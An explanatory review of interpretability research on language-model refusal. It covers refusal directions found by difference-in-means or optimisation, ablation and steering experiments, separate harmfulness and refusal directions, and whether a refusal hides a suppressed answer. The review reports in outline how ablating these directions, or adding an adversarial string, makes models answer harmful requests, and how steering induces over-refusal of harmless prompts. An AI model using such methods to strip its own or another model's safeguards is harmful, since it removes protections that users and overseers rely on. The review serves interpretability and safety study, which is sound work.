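# Detecting conflict between a language model's trained refusals and its internal tendencies

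## What a conflict between a model's output and its internals would be

A chat assistant will sometimes refuse a question that it can answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, ten times each. The model refused some of them more often than not. When it was given the same questions with four options and told to reply with a single letter, it almost never refused, and it chose the right letter about as often on the questions it had mostly refused as on those it had never refused. Picking one of four options is easier than answering unaided, but it still draws on knowledge that could not be seen from the refusals.

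Researchers with access to a model can use tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to read the model's intermediate states and change them while it runs. They can easily find a reading that differs from the output, but it may mean very little. They need a different kind of evidence for the much stronger claim that something inside the model was working against the output, for example that a trained refusal overrode a computation that was leading to an answer.

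### How a model gets from text to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The plain-language guide *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The smallest models have a dozen layers, and the largest Llama 3.1 has 126. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens through several "heads" that each pick up different information. A feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each token position separately.

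Neither part overwrites what it receives; each adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for a vector *x* at one position roughly as follows:

*y* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors before it)

next *x* = *y* + MLP(*y*)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation. Nearly all the methods in this field read or alter activations. At the first layer, the activation encodes little beyond the identity of the token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. In Barolo's illustration, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and progressively smaller probabilities to thousands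 of other tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again.

A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other, and its first token is usually enough to identify it. Among the replies that Epifantsev and colleagues collected from Llama, 99.5% of the refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the other replies. Researchers therefore often use the probability of that token as a proxy for refusal, or search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Both measures are crude. Arditi and colleagues point out that phrase-matching does not show whether a reply is coherent or whether it contains something harmful anyway.

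### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. This model continues documents, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue. Post-training turns it into a chat model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same objective to example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models then rank alternative replies, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. Current pipelines add further stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents one open model family, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference alignment, and a last stage that aligns the model with a written charter.

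A chat model receives conversations in a template, with special markers around the user's turn and the assistant's. Much of its behavior depends on those markers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) left the markers out when they asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic chat model, for a poem about cats. The model continued as though the request were a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file.

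Refusing is largely a product of post-training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared checkpoints from several model families and found refusal rates near zero in the base models, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose sharply through the alignment stages in *Apertus 1.5*. These findings make it reasonable to suspect that older behaviour persists beneath a refusal, but they don't show that it does. Standard fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model, so the older behaviour may not survive intact.

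### Reading and changing activations

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property appears to vary. To find one, researchers commonly run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. They then use the projection of a new activation onto the resulting vector *r* as a measure of the property. Any other difference between the two sets also affects *r*, so a direction's label is a hypothesis about what it represents.

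A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations on labeled texts, such as true and false statements or texts with different emotional content, then trains the classifier on some of the activations and tests it on the rest. Accurate predictions on the test activations show that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

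Steering adds a direction *r* to the activations *x* while the model runs, giving *x* + α*r*. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activations the opposite way. If the output changes in a way that matches the direction's label, the direction can cause the behaviour, at least at that strength. A large α can push activations well outside the range that ordinary text produces, which makes the result weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary text.

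Ablation removes part of a model's computation to see what depended on it. To ablate a direction *r* of length one, researchers replace the activation *x* with *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*, which removes only the part of *x* lying along *r*. They also ablate whole components, for instance by replacing the output of an attention head with zeros or with its average. Other components may compensate for the missing one, an effect known as self-repair, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. A small change after an ablation may therefore mean either that the ablated part did little or that other components compensated for its removal.

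### Four ways for the inside and the outside to differ

A mismatch is an internal readout that points to a different response from the one the model gives. The readout may be a probe's verdict, a projection onto a direction, or the output of a lens, a method that turns an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. The literature on refusals and withheld answers contains four main kinds of mismatch:

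- A model refuses a request that it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report cases of this, with activations that resemble those for ordinary harmless requests.
- A model complies with a request that it represents as harmful. In a summary of the same work, Zhao and colleagues describe jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) that weaken the refusal signal and leave much of the harm signal in place.
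- A model states one answer while representing another. Censored models, which developers have trained to deny or evade certain facts, are the obvious place to look.
- A model acts against a preference that it has expressed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers made replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 open with the option the model had earlier ranked lower, and a lens picked up the word "BUT", which the replies themselves rarely acted on.

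These different findings need different explanations. The first two compare an assessment of the request with what the model does about it. The third compares two answers to one question, and the fourth compares two choices the same model makes in different circumstances.

### What "underlying tendency" could mean

In all four cases, it is unclear whether the readout shows what the model was really inclined to do, because "inclined" could mean several things. For one of the refused biology questions, the inclination could be what the base model would have written next, which might well be an answer. It could also be a lens reading at some middle layer, the stored knowledge that the multiple-choice format brought out, or the model's choice when offered this task alongside others. Or it could be the model's representation of the question as harmful or harmless, which agrees with the refusal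 if it comes out as harmful. There is no reason to expect these five measurements to agree.

A model can have a tendency as judged by its elicited preferences but not as judged by its base model's behaviour. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a test in which the user's message promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, then breaks off just before the result. In one version, heads led to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked among its favourites and tails to one it had ranked near the bottom. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it showed the same lean towards the preferred task, while the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed close to even.

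A base model may also represent a request as dangerous and still carry on writing. This would follow from the suggestion in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) that pretraining supplies the concepts of harm and fine-tuning connects them to refusal. The researchers decomposed the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are learned directions with verbal labels. Features for particular dangers were mostly active on the kind of text found in pretraining. They fed into more general "harmful request" features, typically active in conversations, which in turn fed into refusal. The judgement that refusal depends on also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal tracked harm in two of them and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth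 was unclear.

Some refusals suppress only a guess. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. Without the chat template, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". With the template, it apologised and reported no record of him. Features that promote the name of a sport were still active during the apology, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Somebody looking only at the internals might mistake the guess for an answer the model knew and withheld.

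The word "underlying" also suggests that something beneath the assistant could have a tendency. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the network is an agent with its own aims that only plays the assistant. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, a simple mechanism picks which character to present. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, and they don't think the current evidence counts for much either way. The causal question can be asked without settling which view is right.

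### Why a mismatch is not yet a conflict

A conflict here means a mismatch between a model's output and an internal representation that demonstrably pushes the output the other way. To show this, researchers have to strengthen or remove that representation and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Removing the refusal signal and getting an answer shows what caused the refusal, but not whether anything was opposing it, because the model may simply answer when nothing stops it.

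This matters because models form and drop candidate outputs all the time. McDougall and colleagues give the example of the phrase "All's fair in love and". In GPT-2 Small, an early model with no chat training, the lower layers tend to predict "love" as the next word because it has already occurred. An attention head in a late layer detects that prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, so that "war" can become the top prediction. Just before that head, the model appears to favour "love", but nobody would say that it was forced to output "war". The head improves the model's predictions overall, and similar heads exist in other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced heads that lower the score of a repeated name in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that this suppression develops during training, after the copying that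 it corrects.

A readout can even differ from the output while helping to produce it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "Texas" was a step in the calculation, so it would be a mistake to count it as a rival answer.

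The same experiments include a case much closer to refusal. The "can't answer" features that prevailed for Michael Batkin seem to be on by default in any conversation. For Michael Jordan, features that represent a familiar name and a known answer suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". Damping the known-answer features sometimes made the model express uncertainty instead. The researchers had to intervene much more strongly than the features' normal activity, so they may have found only part of the mechanism. But if this account is roughly right, an ordinary correct answer from this model involves suppressing the beginnings of a refusal, and nobody takes that as evidence that the model is reluctant to answer.

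The term "conflict" therefore implies little about where the opposition came from. The "love" prediction might qualify, since removing the suppressing head raises its score again, even though GPT-2 Small had no refusal training. An intervention can establish that two parts of a computation push in opposite directions, but finding out whether post-training introduced one of them requires a comparison with the base model.

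## The refusal direction

The best-known intervention on refusal removes one direction from a model's activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiments support a weaker claim than that the models already tended towards answering and the direction suppressed that tendency. This is partly because of how the researchers found the direction and partly because of what removing it does to the rest of the computation.

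### Finding the direction

The search starts with 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks, such as requests for a phishing scam or a guide to trespassing, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that includes a request for a Memorial Day speech. Arditi and colleagues ran each chat model on both sets and recorded its activations at every layer for the template tokens between the user's instruction and the start of the reply.

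For every layer and token position, they computed the difference in means, *r* = *μ* − *ν*, where *μ* is the average activation over the harmful instructions and *ν* the average over the harmless ones.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five of these template tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers chose among them by intervening on the model in two ways. To ablate a candidate *r*, they replaced each activation *x* with *x* − (*r̂*·*x*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* rescaled to length one and *r̂*·*x* is the projection of *x* onto that direction. They did this at every layer and token position, which removed the component along *r̂* from the entire residual stream. To add *r*, they replaced *x* with *x* + *r* only at the layer that *r* came from.

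To score 160 candidates quickly, they used the summed probability *P* of the one or two tokens that typically open a model's refusals. The log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), are above zero when refusal is more likely than not. They tested the candidates on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions, and chose the one whose ablation lowered the log-odds most on the harmful ones, subject to two conditions on the harmless ones. Adding the vector had to push the average log-odds above zero, and ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions almost unchanged. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might work simply by blocking a word such as "I".

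The selected vectors varied in how strongly they induced refusal. Adding the vector brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which is close to certainty, but to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, a probability of about 53%.

The name "refusal direction" is also more specific than the procedure justifies. The two averages come from harmful and harmless instructions, and chat models refuse nearly all the harmful ones and few of the harmless ones, so the data cannot separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. Zhao and colleagues have since separated a harmfulness direction from it. Epifantsev and colleagues sort their prompts by whether the model refused them, which ties the vector more closely to behaviour, although the refused prompts probably still tend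 to be more harmful.

### An example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way with two. Suppose the activations for refused requests average (3, 1) and those for answered requests average (1, 1). The difference *r* is (2, 0), and *r̂* is (1, 0), so the projection of an activation onto *r̂* is its first number.

A new request produces the activation (2.6, 0.4). Its projection is 2.6, closer to the refused average of 3 than to the answered average of 1, so a refusal looks likely. Ablation gives (2.6, 0.4) − 2.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.4), which leaves the second number unchanged.

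| Activation | Projection | After ablation | After adding *r* | After subtracting *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused mean (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Answered mean (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| New request (2.6, 0.4) | 2.6 | (0, 0.4) | (4.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Ablation moves both averages to the same point, with a projection of 0, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two groups. Answered requests normally have a projection of about 1, so a refused request still differs from an ordinary answered one after ablation. Subtracting *r* moves the refused average exactly to where the answered average was, but it also moves the answered average to −1, where neither group normally lies.

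Arditi and colleagues saw the same thing in Gemma 7B, where subtraction brought harmful requests close to harmless ones and pushed harmless ones far outside their usual range. Both interventions cut refusals about equally, but ablation harmed the model's predictions less. On harmless replies that Llama-3 8B had itself written, the prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

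### What the 2024 experiments found

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful instructions not used to find the direction, Llama-3 8B refused 95% before ablation and 1% after. A separate classifier judged 97% of its replies safe before ablation and 15% after, so some of the new replies were neither refusals nor harmful. In Qwen 72B, the largest model, the share of harmful requests that got past refusal rose from 8.5% to 78% on another benchmark.

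Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous, and called a list of present continuous verbs "illegal and unethical".

Ablation did little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 without ablation. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when a user asked for that sentence, so ablation did not work by blocking stock phrases.

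Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and described their work as an existence proof. It showed that one direction was enough to control refusal in these models. It took further work to find out whether this was the only such direction and whether the same would hold in later models.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions were about as effective as those found by averaging and had fewer side effects. In Gemma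 2 2B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it only to 51.4.

They also found whole regions of directions that work. A cone, in this sense, contains every combination

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the vectors *b* are at right angles to one another. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance fell as they added dimensions, and it fell faster in smaller models.

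Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. If *r* and *v* are at right angles, ablating *v* doesn't immediately change the projection onto *r*. But later layers may use the component along *v* to compute the component along *r*, so *r* may weaken there. Ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened an optimised direction at right angles to it in this way, and vice versa. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that ablating either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer, and they found several directions that met this stricter test. Ablating four or more of them together in Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from several layers gave no such improvement.

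This is good evidence against a single control point for refusal, but it is less clear that the directions represent separate reasons for refusing. The researchers optimised all of them towards the same example answers, which they produced by ablating the original difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

### Different reasons for refusing

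A model may also decline because a request is incomplete, because the model lacks the ability to fulfil it, or because the user has mistaken the model for a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified advice and over-refusal. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 32 prompts per category and as many benign ones.

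The directions for different categories differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set had 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. With any of the directions added, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of both groups. This similarity is partly due to the steering strength, which the researchers chose to produce at least 90% refusal on the prompts that called for it. But refusals of the two groups also rose together at weaker settings. The style of the refusals did vary with the direction. The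 direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Ablation gave less consistent results. Ablating a direction from a single category turned 0% to 14% of refusals into answers in Gemma 2 9B, and 14% to 39% in Llama-3 8B. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81% and 70% into answers, respectively. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared core that no single category captures well. The low single-category figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that ablating a safety direction made refusals on safety prompts fall sharply while 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories remained. Each direction came from only 32 prompts, so some of the variation may be noise.

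The shared core makes imposed refusals harder to detect. A model that declines to answer because a question lacks a crucial detail is not withholding an answer, but part of its internal state may resemble that of a model refusing on safety grounds. A high projection onto a refusal direction is therefore not enough by itself to distinguish the two cases.

### Breaking the direction into features

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. These small networks learn to rebuild an activation as the sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

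Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often when a model rightly refused than when it rightly complied. A small group of these features recurred across their 11 categories, while a larger number were specific to one or a few. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features reproduced the rise in refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. Combining the top features also recovered most of each category's original direction, with cosine similarities typically between 0.85 and 0.97. So the 11 directions appear to be different mixtures of overlapping sets of features. The features' labels warrant some caution, because several shared features seemed to be about harm on one set of prompts and about the model's limitations on another.

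In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used ablation to look for the features that refusal depends on. For each harmful prompt, they started with the features that best matched the refusal direction, then discarded those whose removal made little difference. With the remaining features ablated, Llama-3.1 8B answered 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma 2 2B answered 33%. Some of these features had labels related to harm or violence, but most had labels related to programming or punctuation. This may be because the labels are poor or because the features serve general functions in the network.

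Many of the features that seemed to cause refusal were inactive on the prompts in question, including 77 of the 110 in Llama. When the researchers ablated only the active features, the number of prompts that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372. They infer that removing some features activated others that had been inactive, and that these backups then supported the refusal. McDougall and colleagues studied this kind of self-repair in attention heads.

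### Newer models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before replying. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information.

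| Model | No ablation | One difference-in-means direction | Five of Winninger's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

One direction was nearly enough in the smallest model but had almost no effect in the two largest. Size alone cannot explain this, because a single direction worked in the older Qwen 72B. It also produced a rate of 65% in Qwen2.5 7B, which is not a reasoning model. Something in the newer training, perhaps the long reasoning, may spread refusal more widely.

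The extra directions are less clearly refusal directions, though. Adding the main one to Qwen3 8B induced refusals. Adding the second induced refusals on some sentences but soon produced nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had no clear effect. Winninger also warns that scores depend on the model that grades the replies and on the wording of its instructions, so comparisons with other studies are rough.

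Single directions still work in current models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found one in each of eight models, including Qwen3.5 27B and a small Gemma 4. They appended a word to each of 96 prompts, using 24 pairs such as "bomb" and "garden", and measured how the activation just before the reply differed within each pair. They then averaged these differences to get the direction. The request is the same for both words in a pair, so it cancels out, which removes much of the confounding in a comparison between harmful and harmless instructions.

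Adding one and a half times that average shift to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount from prompts with a harm word lowered it by 9 to 28 points. Shifts of equal size in random directions changed it by at most 2 points. These effects are moderate compared with the near-total switch found in 2024, but the shifts were roughly the size that a single word produces. It is still unclear what the direction represents. When Qwen3.5 4B refused a harmless prompt because of an added word, it nearly always treated the word as part of the request, so the direction may represent a change in how the model interprets what the user wants.

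### Does removing the direction reveal a leaning?

If a model answers a request only after the refusal direction is ablated, its refusal depended on that direction, but there may have been no computation pushing it to answer. Suppose the token "I", which opens a refusal, has a score of 6, "Here", which opens an answer, has a score of 2, and every other token scores below 1. Ablation lowers the score of "I" by 5, so the reply now begins with "Here", even though its score is still 2. If some active computation had instead raised "Here" to 5, the model would still have refused before ablation and answered after it, but only in this case would there have been a conflict.

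When Arditi and colleagues instead added the direction, Gemma 7B refused a user's request for a list of verbs. Nobody thinks the model was secretly inclined to refuse that request. It would be odd to treat its behaviour under addition as artificial but its behaviour under ablation as its true preference. A defender of that distinction could reply that removing something is less intrusive than adding something, and the loss figures for Llama-3 8B give that reply some support.

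But ablating the refusal direction seems to change a model's answers rather than reveal ones that refusal training had suppressed. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they were. With the direction removed, it listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Perhaps the direction also helps the model challenge false premises, so removing it disabled part of what produced the first answer. This is a simpler explanation than a leaning towards conspiracy theories that refusal training had kept in check. Also after ablation, Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the ingredients of a bath bomb. Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth isn't flat when asked to prove that it is.

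The result also depends on the prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 22.6% of the requests in one benchmark when it had its system prompt, which instructs it to be safe, and to 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B's system prompt only describes it as a helpful assistant, and its rates were similar with the prompt (79.2%) and without it (74.8%). If Llama-2 7B had an underlying tendency beneath its refusals, the system prompt was enough to change it.

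Ablation may even put a model in a state that it never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This point is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. They tested three common kinds of intervention in language models, including shifting activations along a difference in means, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

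Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it is a concern if it activates pathways that are silent in normal use. Grant and colleagues built small artificial examples in which such a pathway produces exactly the behaviour the researcher expected, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use. They did not test refusal. The nearest equivalent for refusal is the set of silent features that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma, which suggest that an ablated model performs computations that the intact model does not. In Qwen3 1.7B, almost any disturbance seems to weaken refusal. When Winninger ablated random directions in it as a control, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 22% to 45%. Random directions had no such effect in the larger models.

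But text alone can also put a model in a state with little of the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found a string of near-gibberish that made Qwen 1.8B answer many harmful requests. With that string in the prompt, the projection onto the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted from the harmful instruction to the string. Ordinary users don't write such strings, but this result didn't involve editing the activations. The word-sized shifts that Zhang and colleagues used also make it hard to dismiss every steering result as an artefact. These findings strengthen the case that the direction helps to cause refusal in normal use. They don't show whether refusal suppresses an answer, since the string may have kept the model from registering the harmful part of the request.

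A refusal that survives ablation is just as hard to interpret. Removing one difference-in-means direction from Qwen3 8B left it answering only 7% of harmful requests, but removing five directions raised the figure to 73%. A researcher who removed only one might have concluded that the model was firmly disposed to refuse.

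## When a model's judgement of harm and its refusal disagree

Most refusal directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they could represent harm, refusal or some mixture. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading activations at two places in the prompt and by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

### Two places to read the prompt

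When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions. The instruction itself was intact, so the models presumably still had the information they needed to recognize the harm. This suggests that, at least in some cases, refusal forms while the model processes the template tokens.

They therefore compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. Both can reflect the entire instruction, but only the later one reflects the template. Arditi and colleagues had looked for their refusal direction in the activations at the template tokens, which may be why it controlled refusal so well.

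### Four groups of requests

The researchers sorted instructions without jailbreaks into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. In two of the groups, the model behaved as developers want, refusing harmful instructions and accepting harmless ones. The researchers used the average activation of each of these two groups as a reference point. They then tested where the harmful instructions that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused fell relative to those points.

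| Group | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by what the model did next. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions. The last token of the instruction was the only position where activations for both groups clustered by harmfulness in every model they tested, which were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

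A reading that works at only one token can be distorted by anything else that varies at that token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took a harm direction from the same position in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's final token explained the projections onto this direction. For instance, if most harmful examples end in a word and most harmless ones in a full stop, the difference between their average activations will partly encode punctuation. The researchers stopped comparing the refusal direction with the harm direction. But after they corrected for the final token, the projections still had a correlation of 0.74 between models trained on the same mix of data, so the harm direction seems to encode something besides the ending.

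The clusters that Zhao and colleagues saw could have come from how the prompts ended, if the refused harmless prompts tended to end like the accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues themselves raise a different objection. Activations at the end of the prompt might also group by harmfulness, with the model having misjudged some requests by then. It would refuse a harmless request because it represented that request as harmful. The clusters would look the same either way, so the researchers needed an intervention to tell the two explanations apart.

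### Scoring a "belief"

To measure disagreement in individual prompts, the researchers turned the clusters into a score. For an activation *h* at a given layer and position, it is

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the average for refused harmful instructions, *μ*₂ is the average for accepted harmless ones, and cos is cosine similarity. They averaged *s* over the middle layers. At the last token of the instruction they call the result the model's belief about harmfulness, and at the last token of the prompt its belief about refusal.

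Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. At the end of the instruction, its activation might have a similarity of 0.58 to the refused harmful average and 0.70 to the accepted harmless average, for a score of −0.12. At the end of the prompt, the similarities might be 0.74 and 0.61, for a score of 0.13. The method is designed to detect this difference in sign.

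"Belief" here means a position in activation space relative to two averages, which doesn't show that the model holds a view or could report one. The reference groups also can't justify the names of the two scores, because the model refused all the harmful reference instructions and accepted all the harmless ones. The names are justified only by where the two mixed groups fall (harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused), so they depend on whether those prompts, which may be unusual, are representative.

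### Asking the model about harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless instructions, but so did adding the refusal direction, so a rise in refusals couldn't show that the two directions did different things.

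The reply-inversion test is designed so that recognising harm leads to an affirmative answer. The prompt describes what a user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The slides for the paper give two examples.

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
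|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal when the model receives a plain instruction and to "Certainly" when it receives the question about harm. A direction that only promoted words of refusal, or only words of agreement, could not do both. A change in how the model represents the request would explain both results, but punctuation would not.

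The refusal direction pushes towards "No" in both rows. For the bomb request, "No" means the request is safe, which would be an odd effect for a direction that represents danger. The result makes more sense if the direction promotes negative replies fairly directly.

Zhao and colleagues also take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test is weaker evidence for this than for what the harmfulness direction does, because if the refusal direction promotes "No" whatever the question, the model would give that answer even if its judgement had changed.

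A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. If adding the refusal direction makes the model comply by answering "No", the reader argued, the direction hasn't produced a refusal and perhaps doesn't control refusal. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to bring out whichever tokens have a refusing sense in the context. When the model isn't told to pick one of two words, they said, steering may make it ignore the question and decline, or it may still answer something like "No". They agreed that it was worth finding out whether models represent declining itself or whether their refusals amount to producing certain tokens.

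A direction that favours "no" in many contexts will also be active when a model gives an honest negative answer, so its activity alone is not enough to identify an imposed refusal.

Later attempts to reproduce the steering result had mixed success. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of the judgements made by Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially flipped 23%, but in a controlled comparison with random directions of equal size, it flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence from that work therefore rests on the Qwen model. The separation between harm and refusal did extend to GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the two readouts had a cosine similarity of only 0.16.

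### How the two directions align across layers

Zhao and colleagues reported that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how this similarity changes from layer to layer, using the average difference between 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at each of the two token positions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the similarity between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and drops through the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at layer 28. Across five model families, the two directions separated most cleanly in Llama and Gemma at the layers the researchers selected, and less cleanly in Mistral and Qwen. The Qwen result is a little surprising, given the low similarity in most of its layers.

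A claim that a model represents a request as harmless but refuses it therefore depends on the layer. The belief score averages over the middle layers, where the two directions are most alike in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores can still disagree there because they use activations from different tokens, but they are less independent than the directions' low similarity in the late layers would suggest.

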